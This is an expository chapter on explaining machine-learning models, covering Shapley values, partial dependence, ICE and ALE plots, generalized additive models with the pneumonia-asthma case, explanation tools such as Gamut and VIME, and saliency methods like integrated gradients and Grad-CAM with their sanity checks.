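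They tried this on COMPAS, a proprietary model that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. They could not inspect the model, so they studied models that predicted its scores from public criminal records in Broward County, Florida. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the models they considered relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing importance measures computed over sets of good models, such as these ranges, are unstable.

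### Background data and impossible records

Shapley values depend on the *background data*, the records the software averages over when it treats a feature as absent. The employed homeowner's scores of 6.5 and 4.5 come from a comparison with all applicants. Compared only with employed applicants, half of whom own homes, she gets 0 for employment and 5 for her home. Compared with a single applicant who is neither employed nor a homeowner, she gets 12 and 8. Each pair of scores is correct for its comparison. But if the background for the horse photographs contained only tagged pictures, the copyright tag would get a score of 0, however much the classifier depended on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every attribution method, including those that use gradients, makes such assumptions, and offers a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

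Correlated features cause a second problem, because changing one column alone can create records that could not exist. Shuffling E without E2 produces applicants who are employed on one form and unemployed on the other. In larger datasets it can produce retired children, or people who finished school before they were born, examples that *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) takes from earlier work. A weighted sum handles such records predictably. A random forest or neural network was not trained on anything like them, and its output there may have little to do with its output for real people. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) gives this as the reason correlated features get inflated scores in these models. Correlation can therefore lower a score, when the model divides its weight among similar columns, or raise it, when the model gives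 erratic output on impossible records, and the practitioner can't tell from the bar chart which has happened.

One remedy is to shuffle a feature only among records that resemble each other in the remaining columns. This keeps the records realistic but changes what the score measures, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) warns. If the bank shuffles E only among applicants with the same E2, E's values don't change, so E scores zero. E2 also scores zero, because the score now measures what a column adds beyond all the others, and neither copy adds anything. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* proposes newer ways to restrict the shuffle, some of which convert each feature to a bell-curve scale before shuffling and convert it back afterwards.

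Shapley values involve the same choice. The *marginal* version varies the absent features independently of the known ones, as in the calculations above, while the *conditional* version uses only values that fit the known ones. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but usually estimated it as if the features were independent, which gives the marginal one. Suppose the bank's model is 10E + 6H and never uses the copy E2. For an applicant with all three equal to 1, the marginal scores are 5 for E, 0 for E2 and 3 for H. The conditional scores are 2.5, 2.5 and 3, because knowing E2 gives the same information as knowing E.

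Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The conditional version gave credit to body mass index, which was not one of the model's inputs. This is misleading for someone debugging the model, but it could help an auditor check whether the model uses a substitute for a protected characteristic that the designers left out.

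Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values should depend on the purpose, and they ran one test for each purpose. In the first, they trained a linear model on loans from the LendingClub website to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, in that order, to their mean. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much more than the conditional one. This was to be expected, because in a linear model the marginal score is exactly the change in the prediction from setting a feature to its mean. In the second test, they used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, but simulated the response to a drug as the sum of 40 of them plus noise. The conditional ranking recovered more of those 40 genes, because the model had picked single genes out of correlated groups and the marginal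 version gave no credit to the rest. An alternative was to train a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes and then use the marginal version.

The marginal version is usually the better choice for finding out what a particular model relies on, although it evaluates the model on impossible records. The conditional version avoids such records but requires an estimate of how every group of features depends on every other. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) counts that estimation as a disadvantage and describes the debate between the two versions as ongoing.

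### Importance to the model and causes in the world

None of these scores shows what would happen if someone changed a feature in reality. Suppose homeowners repay their loans more often because they tend to be wealthier. The model is right to use home ownership, and the feature's importance score is justified. But a rejected applicant who spends her savings on a house may become less able to repay, even as the model gives her a higher rating. If the model also uses savings, her rating might not rise by the expected amount, because buying the house changes both inputs and the attribution considered each one separately.

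According to Sarpong and Commey, most attribution methods measure association relative to a chosen reference, and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose that people rarely state and that rarely hold. The word "interventional" adds to the confusion. Chen and colleagues use it for the marginal version because that version overwrites some of the model's inputs. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) uses it for a third version, which accounts for how the other features would change if someone changed the known ones in the world. Computing this third version requires causal knowledge from outside the model, such as at least a partial ordering of which features can influence which. Conditional scores do not supply this knowledge, even though they did better at finding the 40 genes. They spread credit over every gene that correlates with a cause, which gives a biologist candidates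 for further experiments.

### Averaging local scores into a ranking

The standard global SHAP chart ranks features by mean absolute score, so whatever background is chosen, it can give a low rank to a feature that has a large effect on a few people. For example, a feature that adds 25 points for 1% of applicants, subtracts 25 for another 1%, and does nothing for everyone else has a mean absolute score of 0.5. A feature that moves every applicant's score up or down by one point has a mean absolute score of 1 and ranks higher, even though the rare feature may decide whether some people get a loan.

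In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) studied how developers use this chart. In the summer of 2020 they interviewed ten people with experience of explanation tools, nine of whom had used SHAP. All ten used global rankings by mean absolute score at some point in their work, for example to check a model against expectations or to decide which features to examine more closely. They knew that the average can hide rare but influential features.

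Seven of the ten came back for a second study. Each looked at a model in a computational notebook with the standard chart and plots of the individual scores, then described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to a non-specialist, and how they would go about debugging it. They then answered again with a second notebook that added three more rankings:

- The *range* is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest score, so it picks out features that matter greatly to at least a few records.
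- The *typical range* runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile and ignores the extremes.
- The *frequency in the top three* is the share of records for which the feature has one of the three largest scores.

Four participants saw a model that uses 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The other three, who worked with medical data, saw a model that uses health survey data to predict the risk of death. In the census model, capital gain ranks third by mean absolute score, but it is among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours have a lower mean (0.43 against 0.73) but are in the top three for 34%. Capital loss ranks eighth by mean and second by range, because of a few extreme values.

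Five of the seven looked for features whose position changed between rankings and tried to find out why. One concluded that outliers had pulled capital gain into the top three. Another checked diastolic blood pressure because of the frequency ranking and found patients with readings below 20, which are hardly realistic and probably came from missing values or typing errors. Three participants looked for features that scored highly on all the rankings and became more confident about those. Overall, though, the extra charts made people less sure of what they had said about the model. One said the charts had "broadened my confidence intervals" on each feature's importance.

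Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this loss of confidence, a reasonable aim given how readily people accept a single ranking. But they did not test whether anyone's description of the model became more accurate. Everyone saw the standard chart first, so some of the doubts may have come from looking a second time. Participants also largely followed the short notes on what each ranking was good for. The problem with the blood pressure data is the most convincing result, because it concerns an error that someone can check. Several participants doubted that they would have time for four rankings in their own work, and the two models had far fewer features than many in industry.

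### Grouping records by their explanations

Another way to avoid a misleading average is to split the records into groups first. Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built *SUBPLEX*, a tool that groups records by their local explanations. Two applicants fall into the same group if the model seems to score them for similar reasons, even if they differ in other respects. SUBPLEX takes each record's attribution scores from LIME or a similar method, compresses them to a few dimensions, and applies k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters. It then plots each record as a dot, with similar explanations close together, beside bar charts of each group's average scores. Users can circle dots to make new groups and send any group back to their notebook for further analysis.

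To test the clustering, Chan and colleagues generated 10,000 records in which feature A predicted the label for one half and feature B predicted it for the other. Grouping the LIME scores recovered the two halves. It still did so when the team added thousands of columns of noise, provided they compressed the scores first. The method can therefore find two clearly separate patterns in a model's behaviour, though real models may not divide so neatly.

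The team then worked with a finance expert on a neural network that accepted or rejected 6,600 credit applicants using 37 features. He first found five groups of applicants with different leading features, such as recent credit enquiries in one and the age of the applicant's accounts in another. He also found a group with no high scores and removed it as noise. Later, he added random features to the data and trained the network again. The network gave these features little weight in the groups with clear leading features, but seemed to give them more in the groups without any. The earlier removal therefore looks risky, since the model may be least reliable for applicants whose explanations show no clear pattern.

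Five data scientists explored SUBPLEX in interviews of about an hour. When they compared groups and saw that a feature scored surprisingly high in one or two, they suspected overfitting, leakage or faulty explanations. They were sceptical of the map, and several asked where its axes were. Their caution was justified, because SUBPLEX shrinks distances within each cluster by 30% when it places the points that anchor the map, which makes groups look more distinct than they are. K-means also returns as many clusters as the user requests, whether or not they exist. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single real dataset and did not measure performance, so it is unknown whether people find more faults by grouping explanations this way than by reading the ordinary ranking.

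## Plots of how a prediction responds to a feature

A bar chart of feature importance can rank income first without showing whether a loan model's score rises steadily with income, levels off, or jumps at one value. To find out, practitioners plot the model's output against the feature. Three such plots are common, and they differ in which records the software runs through the model and what it averages.

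### Partial dependence and individual curves

Jerome Friedman introduced the *partial dependence plot* in 2001. To find the curve's height at an income of 30,000, the software writes 30,000 into the income column of every record, leaves the other columns alone, runs the model and averages the outputs. It repeats this for other incomes and joins the points. For n records, the height at the value x is

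PD(x) = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> f(x, r<sub>i</sub>)

where r<sub>i</sub> stands for the other features of record i. Where the curve rises, the model's average output rises when this feature alone increases.

For the bank's model, f = 10E + 6H + 4EH, the partial dependence on employment is 3 points without a job and 15 with one, a rise of 12. But no applicant's score changes by 12, because a job adds 14 points for homeowners and 10 for everyone else.

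Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed drawing a separate curve for each record. The *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) curve of record i is

ICE<sub>i</sub>(x) = f(x, r<sub>i</sub>)

and the partial dependence curve is the average of all the ICE curves. If the ICE curves are parallel, the feature has the same effect on every record. If they differ in shape, its effect depends on other features, which statisticians call an *interaction*.

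The average can hide an interaction completely. Suppose a model's output is x for half of the records and −x for the other half, and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1 in both halves. At x = 0.8, half of the outputs are 0.8 and half are −0.8, so the average is 0. The same is true at every other value of x, so the partial dependence plot is a flat line. The ICE plot shows two lines that cross at zero. Permutation importance also shows that the model uses x. If the labels equal the outputs, shuffling x raises the mean squared error from 0 to about 2/3, twice the variance of the output. A high importance score beside a flat partial dependence curve is therefore a reason to check the individual curves.

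Goldstein and colleagues found a similar case in a clinical trial. They trained a model on 156 patients to predict the severity of depression after 15 weeks from the treatment (cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine) and 37 other features. The partial dependence plot for treatment was flat, but the lines for individual patients crossed. Switching a patient from therapy to the drug changed the predicted score by between −3 and +3 points, a spread of almost 20% of the observed range. Colouring the lines by marital status showed that the model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

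With so few patients, the model may have learned a pattern that arose by chance in the sample. To test this, Goldstein and colleagues simulated 19 datasets in which the treatment did not interact with anything, trained the same kind of model on each, and placed the real plot among the 19 others. If there is no real interaction, a viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot. They judged that the real plot stood out clearly, but they do not report showing the 20 plots to anyone who hadn't already seen the real one.

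ICE plots become hard to read when the curves start at different heights. Subtracting from each curve its value at one point, usually the feature's minimum, makes them all zero at that point. With many records the curves also overlap, as *VINE* (2019) points out. Drawing only a sample of the curves helps, but the sample may leave out a small group that the model treats differently.

### Correlated features and accumulated local effects

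Like permutation importance, both plots change one column and keep the rest, so they can run the model on impossible records. Suppose the bank records age and years in work. To find the partial dependence at age 20, the software sets every applicant's age to 20, including those who have worked for 35 years, and averages the model's predictions for all of them with equal weight.

ICE plots can at least show where this happens if each curve has a dot at the record's actual value. Goldstein and colleagues did this for a model that predicts the quality of white wine. For many wines low in alcohol, predicted quality fell and then rose as pH increased. The rising part had no dots, so no such wine in the data supported it.

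Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, showed that the average can be far from a feature's true effect. He trained a decision tree on 200 generated records in which two features, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>, were nearly equal and the label was x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>², without noise. The true effect of x<sub>1</sub> is a straight line, but the tree's partial dependence curve was much too high at low values of x<sub>1</sub>. This happened because the tree overestimated the output where x<sub>1</sub> is low and x<sub>2</sub> is high, a region without any records.

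One fix is to average only over records whose x<sub>1</sub> is close to the value in question. This avoids impossible records but mixes the effects of the two features. Near x<sub>1</sub> = 0.3, x<sub>2</sub> is also about 0.3, so the average output is about 0.3 + 0.09 = 0.39. Near x<sub>1</sub> = 0.8, it is about 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. The curve rises by about 1.05 between these points, but x<sub>1</sub> contributes only 0.5 of that.

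Apley's solution, *accumulated local effects* (ALE), averages changes in the output instead of the output itself:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of records in each.
2. For each record in an interval, run the model with the feature at the interval's lower edge and again at its upper edge, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
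4. Add up these averages from left to right, then shift the whole curve so that its average over the data is zero.

In symbols,

ALE(x) = Σ<sub>k ≤ k(x)</sub> (1/n<sub>k</sub>) Σ<sub>i in interval k</sub> [ f(z<sub>k</sub>, r<sub>i</sub>) − f(z<sub>k−1</sub>, r<sub>i</sub>) ] − c

where z<sub>k−1</sub> and z<sub>k</sub> are the edges of interval k, n<sub>k</sub> is the number of records in it, k(x) is the interval that contains x, and c is the constant that centres the curve.

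Suppose the bank has three applicants aged between 20 and 30, and changing each one's age from 20 to 30 adds 4, 5 and 6 points, an average of 5. If the average for the applicants between 30 and 40 is 2, the curve is at 0, 5 and 7 points at ages 20, 30 and 40, before centring. Nobody's age changes by more than ten years, so the software never creates a 20-year-old with 35 years of work. In Apley's example, moving any record from x<sub>1</sub> = 0.3 to 0.4 changes the true output by 0.1 whatever x<sub>2</sub> is, so the effect of x<sub>2</sub> cancels. His ALE curves for the tree were close to the true effects of both features.

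ALE also needs only two model runs per record, whereas a partial dependence curve needs one run per record for every plotted point. A 50-point curve therefore takes 25 times as many runs as ALE. The number of intervals in ALE is a compromise, since wide intervals smooth over jumps and narrow ones contain too few records for a stable average. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which presents a rule-based prediction method, uses 20 intervals.

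The difference between an ALE curve's heights at ages 20 and 60 is a sum of changes measured on different people at each age, so it does not predict how one applicant's score would change if her age went from 20 to 60. ALE is also an average, so if the output is x for half of the records and −x for the other half, the ALE curve is as flat as the partial dependence curve.

When features are correlated and interact, their partial dependence and ALE curves can differ without either being wrong. If the output is the product of two positively correlated features, each centred on zero, the partial dependence curve for one of them is flat and the ALE curve is U-shaped. Apley considers it unclear which curve is more meaningful and advises looking at the two features together.

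### Generalized additive models

A *generalized additive model* (GAM) is a glass-box model whose prediction is a constant plus one term for each input feature:

f(x) = β<sub>0</sub> + f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) + f<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>) + … + f<sub>M</sub>(x<sub>M</sub>)

Training determines the shape of each f<sub>j</sub>, which may bend or jump. Linear regression is the special case in which every f<sub>j</sub> is a straight line. A person can make a prediction by reading the height of each curve at the record's value for that feature and adding the heights to the constant. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sum is usually the *log-odds*, which a fixed formula converts to a probability.

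A GAM's plotted curves show the whole model. On the scale where the terms add up, its ICE curves for a feature are parallel, and its partial dependence and ALE curves have the same shape as the model's own curve for that feature, apart from approximation in drawing them.

The additive form also prevents the model from learning interactions between features, such as the bank's rule that having both a job and a home is worth 4 extra points. Newer versions add terms for selected pairs of features, but a pair term is a surface, which is harder to read than a curve. Correlated features are also a problem, because training can split the effect of two nearly identical columns between their curves, just as it can split their importance scores.

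### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. As Caruana (2017) describes it, the aim was to help doctors treat low-risk patients at home with antibiotics and admit high-risk patients to hospital. One method learned readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. The researchers decided against using a more accurate neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

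In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem using a GAM with pair terms. The model's plot for asthma again showed that having asthma lowered the predicted risk.

The pattern was in the data. Doctors knew pneumonia is especially dangerous for people with asthma, so they treated these patients aggressively, often in intensive care. The treatment worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. The records contained outcomes after treatment, and the model predicted those outcomes correctly.

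Using the model to decide who should get treatment would have changed the conditions it had learned from. Suppose a patient's predicted risk is 10% before asthma is counted, and asthma lowers the log-odds by 0.7. The prediction falls to about 5%, and the hospital may send the patient home without the care that had kept asthma patients' risk low. Testing on held-out data could not reveal this danger, because the held-out patients had received the same care as those in the training data.

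The plot made the pattern visible, but someone with medical knowledge had to recognise that it was dangerous. A partial dependence plot of the neural network might also have shown the asthma effect, but with the GAM a reviewer could inspect every term and know that no other effect was hidden. Caruana writes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare* that the GAM's modular form also made such patterns easy to remove.

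### Gamut: the whole model and the single case

Reviewing dozens of curves on paper is slow, and a curve alone doesn't show how the model reached a particular prediction. Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019) built *Gamut*, an interactive tool for GAMs, to study how data scientists review curves and explain individual predictions. They first interviewed four machine-learning researchers and five practitioners and reviewed the literature. From this they listed six things an interface should let people do: explain a prediction, compare predictions, ask what-if questions, find similar records, find regions where the model is uncertain, and rank features by importance.

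Gamut has three linked views. The first shows the model's curves, each with a histogram below it showing how many records support each part of the curve. The second is a *waterfall chart* of one prediction, which starts from the average and adds or subtracts each feature's contribution. The third is a table of the data. When the user selects a record, dots mark its position on every curve, and pointing at another record shows a second waterfall chart for comparison.

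In one example, the model predicts prices of $190,606 and $188,620 for two houses, but for different reasons. The first has a quality rating of 8, which adds $22,295, and the second has a rating of 6, which subtracts $14,340. Since the model is additive, raising any house's rating from 6 to 8 would raise its predicted price by the difference between these two effects, $36,635.

Twelve data scientists from a large technology company each used Gamut to explore two models, guided by about ten questions for each. Half of them had only one year of experience with machine learning. Everyone used both the global curves and the local waterfall charts, often moving between them, because each helped them answer questions that came up while using the other. A curve showed a feature's general effect, and the dots showed whether a particular case was typical. One participant preferred the curves for seeing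 the "overall ecosystem" and wanted individual predictions as case studies. Another noticed in a waterfall chart that many small contributions added up to a substantial part of the prediction, so the top features alone did not explain it.

Novices tended to favour the local charts, more experienced participants used the global ones more, and the most expert switched easily between the two. Participants wanted to understand their data, improve their models and explain to stakeholders which features were predictive. Explaining to stakeholders often meant choosing between a simple account and a complete one.

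All 12 participants answered their questions and wanted to use Gamut on their own data. But they were eager to find reasons for what Gamut showed them without first asking whether it was correct, and some initially mistook a waterfall chart for a description of the whole model. The study had no comparison group using another display, such as SHAP charts, so it shows how people worked with Gamut but not whether they understood the models better. The datasets were small, with at most 1,599 records and 36 features.

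### What-if questions and counterfactuals

To answer a what-if question about a model that isn't additive, the practitioner has to change one or more inputs of a record and run the model again. An ICE curve is a series of such tests on one feature.

A *counterfactual explanation* reverses the question. It is the smallest change to a record that would have led to a different decision. If the bank approves loans at a score of t or more, the software looks for the altered record x′ that minimises

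d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ t

where d measures the distance between the original and altered records. With the bank's model and t = 12, an employed applicant without a home scores 10 and needs only a home to pass. An applicant with neither scores 0. A job alone would bring her to 10 and a home alone to 6, so the smallest successful change is both together. If the practitioner tried one feature at a time, she might conclude that nothing would change the decision.

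With numerical features, which change counts as smallest depends on how the designer scales them. There is no natural way to decide whether 2,000 more in income is a larger change than one more year in the same job, and different scales lead to different counterfactuals. The search may also produce an impossible record. Choosing the most similar real record that received the other decision avoids this, but that record may differ in many features, which makes it harder to see which differences mattered.

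Google's What-If Tool offers several of these methods. Users can edit a record and rerun the model, find the closest record with a different prediction, view partial dependence plots, and arrange the records in a grid by their features. The tool works best for models that make one prediction per record. Das Antar, Molaei and colleagues built a tool for models that make a series of predictions over time (*VIME*, 2024).

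VIME draws the sequences as a *Sankey diagram*, in which bands run from one step to the next and wider bands represent more cases. Users can pick features, zoom in on steps and filter by value. One tab shows the training data and another shows the model's behaviour under the same filters. In the main example, a model of driving through intersections gives a 2.9% chance that cars slow from over 50 miles per hour to a full stop in two seconds, which is physically impossible. The data tab shows only 15 cases of cars stopping at that point, so the model had probably generalised badly from too few examples.

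Filtering differs from editing a record. When VIME's users ask "what if drivers stop while leaving the intersection?", they select sequences in which drivers stop, and those drivers may differ from others in many ways. In this example, 92.68% of the selected sequences involve drivers with past traffic violations. This association among the selected sequences does not show how the model's output would change if one driver stopped and everything else stayed the same.

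Das Antar and colleagues recruited 14 graduate students with machine learning experience to compare the tools. Six examined the driving model, and eight examined a model that forecasts physical functioning in people with multiple sclerosis. Each student recreated an assigned scenario in both VIME and the What-If Tool, in varying order, then chose one tool to explore their own scenarios. Twelve chose VIME, and one of the other two later asked to switch to it.

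Participants found the What-If Tool's grid awkward because it showed only two features at a time, and they had to rebuild a scenario whenever they moved from Shapley values to partial dependence plots. One participant was puzzled that two features had high influence according to their Shapley values, but the partial dependence plot seemed to contradict this. Opposing effects could produce this disagreement by cancelling out in the average and leaving the plot flat, though the study did not investigate the cause. The What-If Tool was better for examining a single sequence, which VIME users could reach only by filtering repeatedly.

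The comparison favoured VIME in some ways. Its designers ran the study on the kind of model it was made for, and they had to adapt the What-If Tool to handle sequences. They recorded participants' preferences and comments but did not count how many model faults people found using each tool. Several participants also treated the training data as the truth when they judged the model, often without questioning its quality. In the pneumonia case, the model agreed with the data, so comparing the two tabs would not have revealed a problem.

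## Heatmaps over images and text

A heatmap, also called a saliency map, shows the importance scores of an image's pixels as colours on the image itself. For text, the software colours the words. Response curves work for features that have a meaning of their own, such as age, but they don't suit images because a single pixel has no such meaning and a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 of them.

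### Gradients and SmoothGrad

The simplest heatmap of a neural network uses the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. If S<sub>c</sub>(x) is the network's score for class c on image x, the map is

M<sub>c</sub>(x) = ∂S<sub>c</sub>(x)/∂x

A derivative of 3 at a pixel means brightening the pixel by a tiny amount raises the score by about three times that amount. A network is a long chain of simple operations, so software can work backwards from the score and get the derivative for every pixel in one pass. LIME needs many runs of the model to explain the same image.

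Gradient maps usually look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found a possible reason when they added a little noise to an image, too little for a person to notice. The network still classified the image correctly, but the derivative for a given pixel fluctuated sharply along the way. They proposed averaging the maps of many noisy copies:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ<sub>k</sub> M<sub>c</sub>(x + g<sub>k</sub>)

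where each g<sub>k</sub> is a fresh sample of random noise. They recommend noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies.

They chose these settings by looking at the maps, since nobody had a correct map to compare them with. A smoother map is easier to read but not necessarily more faithful, because the network may depend on scattered pixels. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses SmoothGrad with about 50 copies and describes the source of the noise as uncertain.

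The colouring also affects what people see. A few pixels often have such extreme values that the rest of the map looks black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile. Many tools drop the signs, which gives evidence for a class and evidence against it the same colour. Some tools multiply the gradient by the pixel values. This makes the map sharper, but some of the sharpness comes from the photograph, and pixels with the value 0 are never highlighted. If black is coded as 0, for example, the map can't highlight a black ball on a white background.

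### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradients have a more basic problem, which a function of one input shows:

F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose a model's output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger values. At x = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0 and a gradient map gives x no importance, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This flattening is called *saturation*. Similarly, if a copyright tag has raised a classifier's confidence score for "horse" to its maximum, making the tag slightly fainter might not change the score.

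Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed *integrated gradients* to solve this. The method compares the input x with a *baseline* x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

IG<sub>i</sub>(x) = (x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x<sub>i</sub> dα

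In the example, x goes from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 1/2 and the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is the whole change in output. With several inputs, the attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called *completeness*. Software approximates the integral by summing gradients at points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough, and advise checking that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).

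The baseline has the same role as the background data for Shapley values. With a baseline of 1.5 in the example, the attribution is 0, because the output is 1 at both the baseline and the input. For the bank's model, f = 10E + 6H + 4EH, the gradient for an employed homeowner is 14 for employment and 10 for the home. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give 12 and 8, the same as her Shapley values when she is compared with an applicant who has neither.

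Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to (1, 3). Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

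They also argued that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, theirs is the only one that has a short list of desirable properties. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply different sets of properties that do identify the method uniquely. Researchers continue to modify the method. For example, *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line from baseline to input with another path.

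### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided single pixels altogether. Their method works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of pattern detectors. Each detector in the last such layer produces a grid of numbers that records how strongly its pattern occurs in each part of the image. These detectors are internal features. Grad-CAM takes three steps:

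1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every grid.
2. Average the gradients over each grid, which gives each detector k a weight α<sub>k</sub> for this class.
3. Multiply each grid A<sup>k</sup> by its weight, add the grids together, and set negative totals to zero.

The map is max(0, Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub>A<sup>k</sup>). Suppose that for "horse" a lettering detector has a weight of 2 and a grass detector has a weight of −1. A cell with 3 units of lettering and 1 of grass gets 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. A cell with no lettering and 4 units of grass gets −4, which becomes 0.

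The grid was 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, so the map is blurry when enlarged to cover the photograph. It can separate the cat from the dog in one picture, but it can't show whether the stripes or the ears led to "tiger cat". To add detail, they multiplied the map by the output of *Guided Backpropagation*, a version of the gradient that discards negative values at certain points on the way back through the network. Guided Backpropagation's own maps are sharp, but they look almost the same whether the user asks about the cat or the dog. The combined method is called *Guided Grad-CAM*.

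### Words instead of pixels

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and convert each one into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers. A word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can, so the gradient is calculated for the numbers in the embedding. To get one score per word, software often multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the results. If a word has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.5, 3), its score is 1 − 3 = −2. Large positive and negative parts can cancel, so a word that looks pale in the heatmap may still have affected the model's output.

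For integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. No word has this embedding, so unlike a black image it isn't a valid input. They justify it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. *Occlusion* instead masks or replaces one word at a time and measures how the output changes. It needs no access to the network's gradients, but it takes at least one run of the network per word.

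Heatmaps of *attention*, the weights that set how much each token draws on the others in many networks, look much like these maps. Sundararajan and colleagues caution against using attention as an attribution, because a word can also influence the output by other routes through the network.

### What the colours leave out

A heatmap shows where a model is sensitive, but not what it responds to there. If the map highlights the copyright tag in a horse photograph, the classifier may be responding to the letters, to a pale rectangle or to any sharp contrast near the edge. An engineer can't tell which from the map alone, but can find out by editing the photograph, for example by replacing the letters and keeping the rectangle.

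A heatmap also doesn't show how the model combined the inputs it used. For the employed homeowner, the model 12E + 8H has the same integrated gradients as the bank's model, 12 for employment and 8 for home ownership. But an employed applicant without a home scores 12 under 12E + 8H and 10 under the bank's model. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between input features or the logic of the network.

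The location of the highlighted parts alone is sometimes enough to reveal a fault. In a model that classified questions by the type of answer they need, Sundararajan and colleagues found that the name "charles" counted as evidence that a question was yes-or-no. In a chemistry network, several atoms of the same molecule had identical scores although they had different neighbours. This led the team to a design flaw. The network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about atom pairs.

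### The randomization tests

All of this assumes that the map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this assumption in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map at each stage. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. In both tests, a map that explains what the original network learned should change substantially.

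The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test of whether a heatmap changes when the model's weights are randomized. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper version of Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed even after every weight was random.

With integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input, a bird in a photograph remained recognisable in the map after several stages of randomization. The rank correlation between the old and new scores also remained high if the researchers ignored the signs. With the signs included, it dropped to about zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers, a change that a person looking at the map could easily have missed.

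### Objections to the tests

Two of the three inventors of integrated gradients had already replied to an earlier version of the work, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). That version used images of handwritten digits, in which nearly 80% of the pixels are black. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero for any network. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, showed that shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a correlation above 0.8 if the same half of their positions is set to zero. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation between the trained and randomized networks fell to about 0.4, and with signs included it fell to zero. These results support the scores more than the heatmaps drawn from them, and Sundararajan and Taly agree that people use the heatmaps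 and that the display of attributions needs more work.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, traced the surviving bird-like shapes to the factor (x − x′) in the formula, which copies the photograph into the map. Without this factor, integrated gradients maps of images soon looked random as the team randomized the model's weights. In a text model that judged whether film reviews were positive, the scores changed after randomization with or without the factor, probably because adding up the numbers in each embedding cancels the factor's effect. They tried only about ten examples of each kind, but they recommend an easy check, which is to compute the map with and without the factor and compare the two.

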